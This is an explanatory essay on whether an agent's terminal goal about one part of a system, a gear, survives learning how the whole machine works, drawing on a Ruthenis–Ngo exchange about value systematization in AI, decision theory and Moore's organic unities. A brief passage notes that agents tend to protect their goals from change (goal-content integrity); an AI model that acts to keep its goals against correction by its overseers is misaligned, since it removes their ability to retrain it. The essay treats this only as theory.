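# Whether a goal about one part of a system survives learning how the whole system works

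## The gear example and what is in dispute

The gear example is a thought experiment about whether an agent's goals stay the same as its knowledge grows. An agent studying a large machine finds a gear, works out the laws of its motion, and wants it to turn once a minute, purely as an end in itself. Later the agent learns how the whole machine works, including what the gear does in it, such as driving a piston. The question is whether the agent still wants exactly what it wanted before.

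Thane Ruthenis, a writer on AI alignment (the study of how to give AI systems the goals that people intend), thought that a goal about one part of a system survives learning how the whole system works. The gear example comes from a discussion under Richard Ngo's post *Value systematization* (2023), and *All of Richard_Ngo's Comments + Replies* preserves it with the participants' names. Ruthenis argued that the agent's model of the gear was locally as correct as it could ever be, so the want "won't change in the light of your model expanding". Ngo, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI, gave several answers to this argument. His post was about how the assorted values that an AI system picks up in training might turn into a few sweeping ones. If a goal about a part stays the same when the system learns about the whole, then learning alone does not cause that change.

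### What the agent wants and what it knows

Ruthenis described the want as a utility function, which is a rule that gives each possible state of the world, or of some part of it, a number for how much the agent wants it. A simple rule for the gear sets u(r) to 1 when r = 1 and to 0 otherwise, where r is the gear's rate in turns per minute. A milder version, u(r) = −|r − 1|, gives a lower number the further the rate is from one. Both versions depend only on r, and neither includes the stroke of the piston or the factory's use of the machine.

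An agent is usually unsure what its actions will lead to. The standard method is to multiply the number u assigns to each possible outcome by that outcome's probability, add up the products, and take the action with the highest total, which is its expected utility. Suppose the agent can pull a red lever or a blue one, and believes that red gives one turn a minute with probability 0.6 and blue with probability 0.9. It pulls blue. Then it learns how the machine works and discovers that the blue lever also opens a valve that usually stalls the gear. It lowers its probability for blue to 0.3 and pulls red from then on, although u has not changed. So a change in what the agent does with the gear after it understands the machine is not by itself a sign that what it wants has changed.

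The gear's turning is also, by stipulation, a terminal value, meaning that the agent wants it for its own sake. A thing has instrumental value to an agent if the agent wants it only because it helps bring about something else. The factory's owner may want the same gear to turn at the same rate because it drives the piston that pumps the water the owner sells. If an electric motor drove the pump instead, the owner would stop caring about the gear, but the agent would still care because it never wanted the gear to turn for any further purpose.

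Ngo is wary of this division. He defines values as what an agent finds terminally desirable and strategies as having only instrumental worth, but says that motivations don't sort cleanly into the two, and that what he calls goals fall in between. His post also has a good example of a terminal value not surviving. Someone values honesty for its own sake, becomes a utilitarian (a person who thinks what matters is maximizing welfare), concludes that honesty was only ever useful as a means, and starts to lie whenever lying is useful. The equivalent for the gear would be an agent that comes to want the machine to run well and keeps the gear turning for that reason. Its behavior might look no different for months, but it would let the gear stop once the machine ran better without it.

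The agent's knowledge is its world-model, an internal description of what exists and how it behaves. In a first comment on the post, Ruthenis describes a world-model as a stack of layers. The bottom layer has a variable for every atom or other small object. Each layer above it has far fewer variables, each summarizing a set of variables from the layer below. A kilogram of steel contains about 10²⁵ atoms, and the single number r summarizes everything about their motion that our agent cares about. These layers are levels of abstraction, each with its own objects, such as atoms, gears or whole machines. The gear's function belongs to the level of the machine, because "drives the piston" isn't true of any gear on its own.

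The last term is ontology, the set of things and properties that a world-model includes. Before the agent studied the machine, its ontology contained gears, axles and rates of turning. Afterwards it also contains pistons and strokes. Learning can add entries like these and leave the old ones unchanged, or it can change the old ones too, so that "gear" or "turn" refers to something different or to nothing. Alignment researchers call it an ontological crisis when an agent's new world-model lacks or redefines the terms of its goal. Much of the disagreement between Ngo and Ruthenis is about how often an agent's ontology gains new entries without changing the old ones.

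### How the discussion got to gears

In his post, Ngo proposed that an agent can come to represent its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones, a process he called value systematization. He modeled the idea on science. Physicists came to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity, and mathematicians came to see Euclid's geometry as a special case of a geometry that drops his fifth postulate. Ngo's clearest example was utilitarianism, which he thought gives clear answers, as relativity does, in cases where what came before it was ill-defined.

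Ruthenis had once held almost the same view but had since dropped it. An agent that terminally values X, Y and Z might discover that some simpler W would generate all three. Ruthenis saw no reason for the agent to then rewrite itself to care about W, since it cares about X, Y and Z. Ruthenis thought that apparent changes of values are mostly translation, in which the agent works out what its values imply at another level of abstraction and uses the result as a shortcut. For example, someone who loves Alice and Bob and has to plan at the scale of nations will find it useful to work for a healthy economy, since that tends to be good for Alice and Bob, but the economy remains a means. People sometimes forget that it was a means, which Ruthenis attributed to drift.

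Ngo replied that this assumes the lower levels survive the discovery of the higher ones intact, and that in science they often don't. Before Darwin, people had a notion that organisms were well fitted to their surroundings, but they had it tangled up with theology. On Ngo's account, Darwin's theory added a new level above that notion and also showed that the old concept was under-specified and had never quite made sense. An agent whose value depends on a concept like that has two options. It can keep the value as it is, although the value then gives no definite answer in many cases, or it can move its concern to the higher level, in which case the lower-level things it used to care about may change a great deal.

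Ruthenis thought that Ngo was conflating ontological crises with the plain translation of goals, and proposed a thought experiment to distinguish them. An agent that has had a perfect world-model from the start never goes through an ontological crisis, because none of its beliefs ever need revising. It would still translate its love of Alice and Bob into economic policy when it had reason to, and the policy would stay wholly subordinate to the love. Ngo said he totally agreed, but he wanted to know why translated goals so often fail to stay subordinate in humans, and he doubted that forgetfulness was the main reason. Human world-models are not perfect, and he thought that people systematize mainly because it makes their values better defined.

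That left the ordinary agent, which has a decent but limited model and learns about a higher level. Ruthenis used friendship as the example. We learn to reason about social groups and whole countries, and this doesn't change how we care about our friends. The example was a poor one, as Ngo explained. A child may belong to a class, a party or a religion and barely understand it. Over the years the child builds an identity around that membership, and friendships with people outside the group become far less likely to last. Learning what the group is does change how people feel about individuals. Ruthenis conceded the point, called people messy, and switched to the example of "literal gears".

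The gear example is cleaner because nobody's identity depends on a gear, so the kind of problem that spoiled the friendship example can't arise. But it is also a retreat, because Ruthenis had set out to describe something common, and Ngo had won the argument about the common case. Some months later, Ngo returned to the thread with a few ways that even the desire about the gear might shift. He admitted that they were a little contrived, but added that valuing anything as basic as one gear's spin was contrived too. Almost all human values, and almost all the values that AI systems will have, are about much more complex things, and a growing model has far more room to change those values.

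### The two conditions

When challenged, Ruthenis stated the claim in general form. Let v(x) be a value an agent places on some thing x. The agent will never want to change v(x) as long as its model of x isn't wrong at the level of abstraction on which v is defined, and v(x) doesn't directly conflict with any of the agent's other values.

The conditions require less knowledge than one might expect, which Ruthenis showed with a shorter version of the friendship example. You love a friend and have an accurate idea of the friend's personality, but you don't know what the friend's job does to society or how cells and atoms produce the friend's mind. Learning either leaves the love as it was, unless you also have terminal preferences about society or about cells. (Most people do have some about society, as Ruthenis allowed, and someone who finds out that a friend's job does harm will probably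 think differently of the friend.) Similarly, the agent can meet both conditions without knowing about the piston above the gear or the atoms inside it.

Ruthenis claims that learning the gear is part of a larger machine gives an agent that meets the two conditions no reason to want to change its goal. Values can still change under this claim. Human values do, in Ruthenis's account, because people learn them as they go along and never stop learning. The forum post *strong coherence anti natural* describes a system with immutable terminal goals as one whose decisions approximately maximize the expected value of a single fixed utility function. In such a system the goal about the gear survives by definition, so there is nothing to dispute. The same post contends that humans and other animals are not built this way and have values only in the looser sense of "contextual influences on decision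 making".

The second condition is needed because learning about the whole can end a goal about a part if it reveals a conflict that the agent had not known about. Suppose that the agent also likes quiet, and learns that its gear drives a hammer. Ruthenis models an agent with two values as maximizing their sum, u₁ + u₂, and on that model the agent's liking for quiet can outweigh its goal about the gear every time while u₁ stays the same. But Ruthenis also suggested that an agent would do well to delete a value that its other values always outweigh, because computing it wastes effort. An agent that did so would lose its goal about the gear after learning what the gear does, even though its model of the gear contained no mistakes.

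Ngo didn't accept the sum as a picture of how people handle such conflicts, at least not people who live by rules. A rule like "don't kill" leaves open what to do when it clashes with another rule, and people who hold it will approve of pulling a lever in one case and condemn a push in another while insisting that levers make no moral difference. Ruthenis answered that one can read a rule as a set of probabilities for the agent's actions and turn these into utilities using the softmax. This formula makes an action's probability proportional to e raised to the power of its utility, so running it backwards gives each action a utility equal to the logarithm of its probability, plus a constant. Ngo thought that this only moved the gap somewhere else, since the result depends very sensitively on free parameters. For illustration, suppose one agent obeys a rule 999 times in 1,000 and another obeys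 it 99,999 times in 100,000. The utility of obeying exceeds that of disobeying by about 6.9 for the first agent and about 11.5 for the second. The two are nearly impossible to tell apart in daily life, but a rival value worth 9 on the same scale would override the rule only in the first. The condition "no other value conflicts" therefore excludes the disputed cases, because the two writers disagree about whether there is already a fact about which value wins when values clash.

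Ngo wrote that he totally agreed with the conditional claim and worried that he and Ruthenis were just talking about different things. He claimed that agents systematize their values insofar as they value simplicity, which he thinks most do strongly. He claimed they also do so insofar as they have an incomplete ontology, as he said every agent does, and want well-defined preferences over a wide range of situations. Most of this is a dispute about how often Ruthenis's conditions hold. A preference for simplicity is an additional value, and it conflicts with v(x) whenever a simpler goal is available, which breaks the second condition. Ruthenis accepted that this happens but doubted that it happens often, since the preference would have to be strong enough to override the values it simplifies, and having no values at all would be simplest.

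Ruthenis's first condition rules out a wrong model but leaves open whether an incomplete one is acceptable. A model can be right in everything it contains and still not settle whether a gear is the same gear after a mechanic has replaced its teeth one by one. If accuracy is enough to meet the condition, the agent in the example meets it, but may still have a reason to revise what it wants when a case comes up that its goal doesn't cover. If the condition also requires a complete model, Ngo's remark about incomplete ontologies implies that no actual agent has ever met it.

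## The argument that the goal survives

Ruthenis ended the gear example by asking "Why would it?" and did not prove that the want stays the same. A proof is short, and writing it out reveals some assumptions that were not stated in the exchange with Ngo.

Let X be the set of states that the gear can be in, and let u be the agent's utility function on X. In the simplest case a state x is just a rate of turning, and u(x) is 1 at one turn a minute and 0 at any other rate. Then the agent learns about the rest of the machine. Let Y be the set of states that the rest can be in, with the piston up or down, a valve open or shut, and so on. The agent's world-model now contains pairs (x, y), each of which gives the state of the gear and the state of everything else. The old goal needs a number for every pair, and there is an obvious way to supply one:

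U(x, y) = u(x)

The agent finds the utility of a pair by taking the old number for the gear and ignoring y. A gear that turns once a minute gets a 1 whether the piston is up or down.

This rule works however complicated Y turns out to be, because it uses nothing about Y. It is also the only rule that makes utility depend only on x and agrees with what the agent wanted before. Any utility that depends only on x is some function g(x), and agreement with the agent's earlier utility requires g = u. The new model may exclude some pairs, for example because a rigid rod stops the gear from turning while the piston stands still, but the rule still assigns a utility to every remaining pair.

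The new model doesn't force the agent to choose anything else. It describes which pairs are possible and how likely they are, while U describes how much the agent wants them. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a set of lecture notes on decision theory, makes the general point that any basic desires are compatible with any beliefs. The notes take this from David Hume, who held that it is not unreasonable to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. On Hume's view, someone whose ultimate goal is to help a distant stranger can coherently keep that goal whatever they find out. This implies only that the agent can keep its goal. Ruthenis made the stronger claim that the agent will never want to change the goal, which requires more premises.

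### Five premises

The full argument needs five of them:

1. The agent's utility depends only on the state of the part.
2. The agent's description of the part is accurate at its own level of abstraction and picks out a definite thing.
3. The utility function covers every state that the new model allows.
4. None of the agent's other values conflicts with this one, and that includes any liking for simplicity.
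5. The agent never confuses what it wants for its own sake with what it wants as a means.

Premises 1 to 3 ensure that there is a U to carry over, and premises 4 and 5 ensure that the agent keeps it. Premises 2 and 4 are fuller versions of Ruthenis's two conditions. Nobody in the comments on *Value systematization* stated premises 1, 3 or 5 as conditions, though Ruthenis came close to premise 1 by making an exception for people with terminal preferences about other levels, and to premise 5 by remarking that an ideal agent would never forget which of its values are terminal.

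Accuracy in premise 2 concerns what the gear is and what it is doing, and doesn't require good forecasts. An agent can know exactly what a turn is and always read the gear's rate correctly, yet be badly wrong about what would make the gear stop.

The formula U(x, y) = u(x) gives every pair a value only if X was complete to begin with. Premise 3 is easy to overlook because the formula seems to cover every pair automatically. Suppose that the gear has always turned steadily, and the agent learns that someone could connect a piston to it. The piston would drag on the gear for part of every turn, so that one half-turn took 20 seconds and the other took 40. The gear would still complete one turn a minute, but it would turn at a rate of 1.5 turns a minute for the first 20 seconds and 0.75 for the other 40. u doesn't determine whether the agent wanted a completed turn every minute or a steady rate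 of one turn a minute, because the two were equivalent while the gear turned steadily.

Such a gap isn't irrational in itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, most decision theorists follow the philosopher Richard Jeffrey in asking only that preferences be "coherently extendible". This means an agent may leave some options unranked, as long as it could rank them without breaking any other requirement of rationality. Our agent meets this condition because it can give the uneven gear a 1, a 0 or anything in between without contradicting its existing preferences. But this also means the old goal doesn't determine which value the agent picks. An agent that picks 1 and an agent that picks 0 both keep all their earlier preferences, but only one of them will object when a mechanic comes to connect the piston.

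Decision theories differ on how many states U has to cover. In Leonard Savage's classic version, the agent ranks every possible assignment of consequences to states, including ones it knows can't happen. *Subjective naturalism in decision theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues for a framework based on Jeffrey's work, in which a model leaves out whatever the agent considers impossible. Premise 3 follows this less demanding standard. The agent doesn't need a number for the uneven gear until it thinks the piston could be connected, but learning how machines work is the kind of thing that makes an agent think so.

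### A plan that changes while the goal doesn't

Suppose a pump stands next to the gear, and the agent can oil it or leave it alone. In the agent's old model, the pump doesn't affect the gear, which turns once a minute with probability 0.9. In the new model, a pipe runs from the pump to the gear's bearing, and the probability is 0.95 if the agent oils the pump and 0.45 if it doesn't. Since u is 1 for one turn a minute and 0 otherwise, the expected utility of each action is the probability that the gear turns once a minute.

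| | Oil the pump | Leave it alone | Gain from oiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| New model | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

An agent with the old model has no reason to touch the pump. With the new model it buys oil, and it may well guard the pump or protest when the owner tries to sell it. Both rows of the table use the same u, although someone who saw only this behavior could conclude that the agent had started to care about pumps.

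The general reason is a line of algebra. Write P(x, y | a) for the probability of a pair given that the agent takes action a. The expected utility of a is

Σₓ Σᵧ P(x, y | a) · u(x) = Σₓ P(x | a) · u(x)

Because u(x) is the same for every y, the sum over y only adds up probabilities, and y drops out. The machine then affects the calculation only through how likely it makes each state of the gear. Learning about the machine can therefore change what this agent does only by changing those probabilities.

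The agent may have built its old model carefully. Suppose a mechanic had been oiling the pump nine days in ten. The gear would then have turned properly on 90% of days (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.90), as the agent believed. The agent's figure would have been right while the mechanic was oiling the pump, and its only mistake would have been thinking that the figure would stay the same if the mechanic quit.

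*The Utility of Pleasure is a Pain for Decision Theory* (Kusser and Spohn, 1992) describes this kind of calculation as working backwards through a causal picture. The agent starts from what it desires intrinsically and gives each cause an extrinsic utility equal to the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its effects. The pump's intrinsic utility is zero in both models, and only its extrinsic utility depends on the pipe.

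Kusser and Spohn also found that the calculation becomes circular when the strength of a desire affects the desired result by some route other than the agent's actions. Their example is a woman who is miserable when she becomes pregnant without wanting a baby, and very happy two years later when she becomes pregnant and does want one. She can't work out how much to want a baby from how happy it would make her, because that happiness depends on how much she wants one. The gear example avoids this problem because wanting a gear to turn affects the gear only through the agent's actions. An agent that wanted to feel pleased about the gear might not avoid it. The argument is therefore safest when u is about the gear itself, as in Ruthenis's version.

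### Separability

The argument depends mostly on Premise 1, which assumes separability. This means that an agent's preferences over one part's states don't depend on the state of everything else. If the agent prefers gear state x to gear state x′ when the rest of the machine is in some state y, then it also prefers x to x′ for every other y.

A terminal utility function over the gear already assumes separability, because the function u assigns one number to each rate of turning, x. Suppose the agent preferred one turn a minute to two while the piston was connected, and two turns to one while it wasn't. No function of x alone could represent both preferences, because the first requires u(1) to be higher than u(2) and the second requires it to be lower. So anyone who lets Ruthenis start from "a terminal utility function over that gear" has already granted a large part of the conclusion.

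Premise 1 requires slightly more than separability, which so far concerns only the order of preferences. An agent might always like one turn a minute best but care ten times as much while the piston is connected, so that the right rate is worth 1 with the piston connected and 0.1 without it. Its order of preference among rates is the same in both cases. But if it has to choose between the gear certainly turning properly with the piston disconnected, worth 0.1, and a one-in-five chance of the gear turning properly with the piston connected, worth 0.2, it takes the gamble. An agent with U(x, y) = u(x) takes the certainty, which it values at 1, over the gamble, which it values at 0.2. Premise 1 requires an agent of this second kind, whose utility doesn't depend on the piston.

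Most agents want more than one thing, and for them the premise has to apply to what the gear contributes to the total. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains when there is such a contribution, using the example of someone looking for a flat who cares about size, location and rent. This person's preferences are weakly separable if the ranking of two flats that differ in only one respect never depends on the other two. Strong separability extends this to flats that differ in several respects at once. A person who prefers a central flat of 50 square meters to a beach flat of 40 when both cost £500, but prefers the beach flat when both cost £400, violates strong separability, because the ranking of size and location together depends on the rent. In 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu proved that, when at least three attributes matter and the preferences are complete and transitive, one can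 represent them as a sum of separate scores if and only if they are strongly separable. (With infinitely many combinations there is a further technical condition.)

The notes call these separate scores subvalues, and they don't depend on belief. A 200-square-meter flat can have a high subvalue for someone who likes space. But the same person might be sorry to hear they were going to live in one, since it would probably be expensive and far from the center.

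The agent from the previous section that likes quiet and learns that its gear drives a hammer is in the same position. Suppose the right rate of turning adds 1 to its total and quiet adds 2. With the hammer connected, running the gear gives 1 and stopping it gives 2, so the agent stops the gear. This agent fails premise 4, and its behavior looks the same as that of an agent that has lost interest in gears. But the gear's subvalue is still 1. If someone shows the agent how to disconnect the hammer, it will do so and start the gear again, for a total of 3, whereas an agent that had stopped caring about the gear would leave things as they were.

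The piston may matter to some agents. The notes suggest that separability could be a test of whether one has identified someone's basic desires correctly. Someone may like a glass of wine now and then but not every day, so that whether they want wine on Tuesday depends on Monday. One can take this apparent failure of separability to mean that "wine on Tuesday" was the wrong description of what they want, and that a better one would mention the day before. By the same reasoning, an agent that wants its gear to turn only while it drives the piston always had a terminal goal about the gear and the piston together, not about the gear alone.

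This defends the argument at some cost. Before the agent studied the machine, it had never compared two states that differed only in the piston, so nothing it had chosen or preferred could show which kind of goal it had. If it turns out to care about the piston, one can always say afterwards that premise 1 was false from the start. That may be true, but it makes the premise hard to check in advance, when it would be most useful to know. It also takes for granted that the right description of a goal was there before the agent could have understood it. (Some philosophers think that a thing's worth really can depend on the whole it belongs to, and call such wholes organic unities.)

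### Utility and desirability

There is a respectable theory in which learning about the machine does change how much an agent wants things. In Jeffrey's decision theory, every proposition that the agent considers possible has a desirability. This includes coarse propositions such as "the agent oils the pump", which leave open much of what the agent cares about. To find the desirability of a proposition A, one divides up the ways in which A could come true, S₁, S₂ and so on, and takes their average, weighted by how probable each one is given A:

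V(A) = Σᵢ P(Sᵢ | A) · V(A and Sᵢ)

Desirability depends on the agent's beliefs because this formula uses probabilities. In the old model, oiling the pump and leaving it alone both have a desirability of 0.9. In the new model, the desirability of oiling it rises to 0.95 and that of leaving it alone falls to 0.45, although u has not changed.

Kusser and Spohn note that in Jeffrey's theory only complete possible worlds have values that don't come from probabilities. For an agent with a single goal, a much less detailed proposition can also have such a value. "The gear turns once a minute" can settle everything the agent cares about, which leaves nothing to average over. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* calls a proposition like this a concern, and calls the agent's utilities for its concerns its intrinsic utility function. In one of the exercises, you want an invitation to a party, stop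 wanting it when you hear that Bob will be there, and want it again when you hear that there will be free beer. Your desire for the invitation reverses twice, but your basic desires may have stayed the same throughout.

Two people can disagree about whether the agent's wants changed and both be right, if they mean different things by "want". If a want is the desirability of a coarse proposition, it changes with almost anything the agent learns. Even the desirability of the gear's turning can change if the agent has a second value, as it did for the agent with the hammer. Ruthenis's claim is about the utility function, which assigns its numbers independently of the agent's beliefs.

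One complication is that Jeffrey permanently set the desirability of any proposition that is certain to be true whatever happens to zero. As a result, even the values of complete states shift as beliefs change. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015), a paper on whether rational people desire things to the degree that they believe them good, discusses this effect. In the gear example, the desirabilities on Jeffrey's scale are found by subtracting the agent's overall expectation from each number. While the agent gives the gear a 0.9 chance of turning properly, proper turning has a desirability of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 and failure has −0.9. After the agent oils the pump and the chance rises to 0.95, the numbers are 0.05 and −0.95. As the agent becomes certain that the gear will turn properly, the desirability of proper turning falls to zero. Jeffrey accepted the consequence that "one who believes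 that a proposition is true cannot desire that it be true", and the paper compares this to Socrates' claim, in Plato's *Symposium*, that people desire only what they don't yet have.

The difference between success and failure stays at 1 as the agent learns more, so the agent has just as much reason to protect the gear as before. Only the zero point moves, though this could look like the goal fading away. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* makes the same point about goodness, arguing that the numbers can vary with belief while the underlying ranking of worlds stays fixed. A utility function has no natural zero, since adding the same amount to every number changes no decision, so a claim that the agent's goal survives should be about the differences.

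### Why the agent wouldn't rewrite itself

All of this shows that the agent can keep its goal. Ruthenis argued that it will, using the case of an agent that values X, Y and Z and discovers a simpler W that generates all three. (The letters stand for values here, not for sets of states.) Suppose the agent wants three gears to each turn once a minute, and then learns that a single shaft drives them all. Wanting the shaft to turn at the right speed is simpler than having three separate wants, and it generates them. Ruthenis thought such a discovery would change "precisely nothing". The agent might watch the shaft when in a hurry, but it would look back at the gears from time to time to make sure they were still turning.

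The argument works as a dilemma. If the shaft and the gears can never come apart, then an agent that cared about the shaft would do exactly what this one does, and switching gains nothing. If they can come apart, switching loses something. Say that each gear slips on the shaft one day in ten, and that it takes an agent who cares about gears to push it back. Keeping the old values leads to three gears turning every day, and switching leads to 2.7 on average. The agent decides whether to switch by the values it has now, and by those values 2.7 is worse than 3. (In writing on AI, the tendency of agents to protect their goals for this reason goes by the name of goal-content integrity.)

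I read Ngo's reply as pointing to a case that this dilemma leaves out, in which W gives an answer and the old values give none.

Suppose someone offers to replace a gear with a belt. The agent's three wants assign no number to belts, but the shaft would still turn at the right speed. Following W in this case sacrifices nothing by the old values, because they don't apply to it. Premise 3 fails here, and Ngo thought it fails for every real agent.

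Another commenter asked Ngo why an agent should treat unclear cases as a problem, when people go with whichever intuition feels stronger at the moment and manage well enough. Even an agent that does want an answer can avoid rewriting itself by using W for belts and keeping its old values for gears. All of its earlier preferences stay in place, so the goal about each gear survives with an addition. The patched goal is more complicated than either the three wants or W alone, and an agent that disliked complication would have a reason to adopt W alone. But that change would then depend on a preference for simplicity, and premise 4 would fail as well. Without that preference, the incomplete ontology gives the agent a reason only to add the patch.

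## Whether a part's worth can depend on the whole

Premise 1 requires an agent whose utility depends only on the state of the part. Value theorists, who study what is good and how good it is, have long disputed whether values can work like that, or always do. Premise 1 is about what one agent wants, not what is good, but an agent that wants whatever is good will violate it if a thing's goodness can depend on its surroundings. Even if goodness never depended on surroundings, an agent's wants still could, and that agent would also violate the premise.

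### Moore's principle and a clock

The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore set the terms of the dispute in the first chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*. He argued that we mustn't assume a whole's value equals the sum of its parts' values, a claim known as the principle of organic unities. His example is a person's consciousness of a beautiful object, which he thought very good. The object has little or no value if nobody is aware of it. Consciousness by itself can't be worth much either, because people are often conscious of dull things and those experiences have little value. The combination is therefore worth more than the sum of the two.

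Moore held that a part "retains exactly the same value" inside a valuable whole as outside it, so an object does not become more valuable when someone looks at it. He compared the mistake of thinking it does to thinking that, because two stones are two, each stone must be two.

Suppose a gear is worth 2 on its own, a frame is worth 1, and the working clock they make is worth 10. On Moore's view, the gear and the frame keep their values inside the clock, and the other 7 belongs to the clock as a whole. Thomas Hurka, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005), compares this with a second reading, which he calls "variability", on which the parts' own values change when they enter the whole. The gear then rises from 2 to 9, the frame stays at 1, and the total is again 10. Hurka points out that the second reading can always reach the same totals as Moore's,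 because it can add to one of the parts whatever Moore adds to the whole.

A formula makes the agreement easy to see. Let g be 1 if the agent has the gear and 0 if it doesn't, let f do the same for the frame, and suppose the agent assembles the clock whenever it has both. Moore's reading gives

V = 2g + f + 7gf

and variability gives

V = (2 + 7f)g + f

Multiplying out the brackets turns the second line into the first, so two agents that each follow one of the formulas will make the same choices among clocks and parts of clocks. Each would give up as much as 9 to get the gear if it already had the frame, but only 2 if it didn't.

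Premise 1 fails on both readings because both include the term 7gf. Moore's doctrine that the part keeps its value doesn't support Ruthenis, because premise 1 is about how much difference the gear makes to the agent's total, and that difference depends on the frame.

Moore tested a thing's intrinsic value by asking whether a universe containing only that thing would be good. One could test an agent the same way, by asking whether it would still want its gear to turn in a universe that contained nothing else. A "yes" wouldn't be enough, because in the clock example the test would correctly value the gear alone at 2 but miss the 7.

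### When the whole reverses a preference

In the clock example, the whole only makes the agent want the gear more. Fletcher (2010), in *Brown and Moore's Value Invariabilism vs Dancy's Variabilism*, gives numbers for a case in which the whole can turn a good thing into something better avoided. A man, A, takes pleasure in believing that B admires him. Most people think this pleasure is worth more if B does admire him than if B loathes him. The first three columns of numbers below are Fletcher's. The last shows what the pleasure contributes, calculated as the value of the combination minus the value of B's attitude.

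| B's real attitude to A | A's pleasure alone | B's attitude alone | Both together | Contribution of the pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admiration | +5 | +5 | +20 | +15 |
| Indifference | +5 | 0 | +3 | +3 |
| Loathing | +5 | −5 | −10 | −5 |

A friend of A's who had these values would want A to have the pleasure in the first two cases and not to have it in the third. No utility function over A's pleasure alone could represent these preferences.

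A defender of the survival argument might use Moore's reading to reply that the friend still places +5 on the pleasure, so the goal about the part has survived. On this reading, the −10 in the last row comes from a further value of −10 that the friend places on the combination of pleasure and loathing. But a defender could give this reply for any set of values, because one can always call the part's value in isolation the goal about the part and assign everything else to wholes. If survival means only this, it's compatible with the friend doing all they can to end the pleasure. The reply also keeps premise 1 by giving up premise 4, because it introduces a conflict between two of the friend's values.

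### Whether anything separates the two readings

Attitudes might distinguish Moore's reading from variability even if choices can't. Hurka's example is deserved punishment. Moore thought that a person's vice and pain are each bad, but that the two together are better than the vice alone. If the vice is worth −5, the pain −3, and their occurring together +4, the total is −4, which is better than −5. On the variability reading, the pain itself changes from −3 to +1, and the total is again −4. But someone who thinks the pain has become good should simply be pleased by it. Hurka rejects this because a decent observer would be glad that justice was done and also pained by the suffering, which Moore's reading allows.

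The same puzzle could arise with the gear. An agent that learns about the machine might keep its old attitude to the gear and add a second attitude to the machine as a whole, or its attitude to the gear might change. Someone who saw only the agent's choices couldn't tell which had happened. To say whether the want stayed as it was, they would also need to know something like what the agent regrets or how it stores its values.

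Philosophers who prefer the variable reading have an argument of their own. Jonathan Dancy, in *Are there organic unities?* (2003), held that even intrinsic value can vary with context, and argued for this from a link between values and reasons. The clock suggests why such a link might favor him. An agent with a frame has a reason of strength 9 to get hold of the gear, and on Moore's view the gear it's trying so hard to get is worth only 2. (Dancy's own position has a further complication. According to Fletcher, he distinguishes the value a part has inside a whole from the value it contributes, and allows a part to contribute less than it has.)

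Campbell Brown's *Two Kinds of Holism about Values* (2007) defends Moore and claims that the connection between values and reasons supports his view. Brown also objects that a variable view multiplies values needlessly, since it gives the gear one value alone and another in the clock when the first is all we need. Fletcher replied that Moore's view multiplies objects instead. To get the cases right, Moore's defenders must treat the pleasure with admiration and the pleasure with loathing as two different objects, each with a fixed value, and they must add a new object wherever their opponents add a new value. I think Fletcher is right that simplicity favors neither side. He also suggested that Dancy's side might have an advantage. When people learn that a punished man was innocent, they seem to change their evaluation of the same punishment, but Moore's defenders have to say that people have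 started to evaluate something else.

On a more radical view, a part isn't the same thing outside its whole. Moore attributed this view to the influence of Hegel. The typical example was an arm, which is supposedly no longer really an arm once someone cuts it off. Moore answered that the dead arm does differ from the living one, but only because cutting it off causes it to lose some of its properties. It doesn't follow that being part of a body belongs to the definition of those properties. And anyone who says "this is part of that whole" must already be able to think of the part separately, or the sentence would have no subject. If Moore is right, when the agent learns that the gear drives a piston, it learns something new about the same gear.

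### Valuing a thing for its history

So far the gear has had some value on its own. A harder case for premise 1 is a thing that someone values for its own sake because of its relation to something else. That sounds contradictory if "for its own sake" means "regardless of anything outside it". Korsgaard (1983), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, argued that philosophers had confused two contrasts. The first, between intrinsic and extrinsic goodness, is about whether a thing's goodness is unconditional or depends on conditions outside it. The second, between final and instrumental goodness, corresponds to the contrast between terminal and instrumental value. Someone who confuses the two will think that anything whose goodness depends on its being pleasant must be a mere means to pleasure. If the contrasts are separate, a thing can be good as an end but only under certain conditions, which makes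 it both a final and an extrinsic good.

Premise 1 requires the gear's value to be unconditional as well as terminal, so calling the agent's goal terminal doesn't show that the goal is independent of the rest of the machine.

Kagan (1998), in *Rethinking intrinsic value*, likewise argued that a thing's value as an end may rest partly on its relations to other things. His best-known example is the pen that Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. Many people would want to preserve this pen for its own sake and wouldn't trade it for a physically identical one. They don't want it as a means to anything, since the signing is over and any pen can write. Kagan also suggested that a thing's value as an end may sometimes depend on its usefulness as a means. The pen fits this suggestion because it was used to bring about a great good.

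A gear's worth could depend on the whole machine. Suppose a gear drove a town's water pump for eighty years before going out of use. A historian might put it in a museum and want it for its own sake because of what it did. Learning the gear's function would have given the historian a terminal value, so facts about the whole can matter to terminal values as well as to plans.

This is awkward for Ruthenis's two conditions. Suppose you find an old pen in a drawer. You know how it's made and what it can do, and you like it a little. Then you learn that Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation with it, and now you care about it a great deal. Your model of the pen as a physical object had no errors, and the news doesn't conflict with your other values. Ruthenis could answer that the value you place on the pen is defined at a level of abstraction that includes its history, and that your model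 had a gap there. But this answer depends on knowing which level a value belongs to, and before the discovery you might have said that you just liked the pen.

### Valuing the whole state of affairs

A defender of Moore's view can say that people value a state of affairs, namely that the pen which signed the Proclamation still exists, rather than the pen itself. The pen's history is part of this state, so the state's value needn't depend on anything outside it.

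Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (2000), in *A distinction in value*, objected that this gets the order of explanation backwards. If the pen's continued existence is valuable, that is because the pen itself is valuable. They thought philosophers had wanted to reduce the value of things to the value of states because of a mistaken belief that the right response to value is always to prefer or promote something. People also respond to a relic in other ways, such as treating it with care.

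The objection may well be right about value, but it matters less to Ruthenis's claim, which is about a utility function. A utility function assigns numbers to states, so it represents the pen's value by giving higher numbers to states in which this pen, with this history, survives. This doesn't settle whether the value belongs primarily to the pen or to the state. Either way, the number depends on the pen's history as well as its physical condition.

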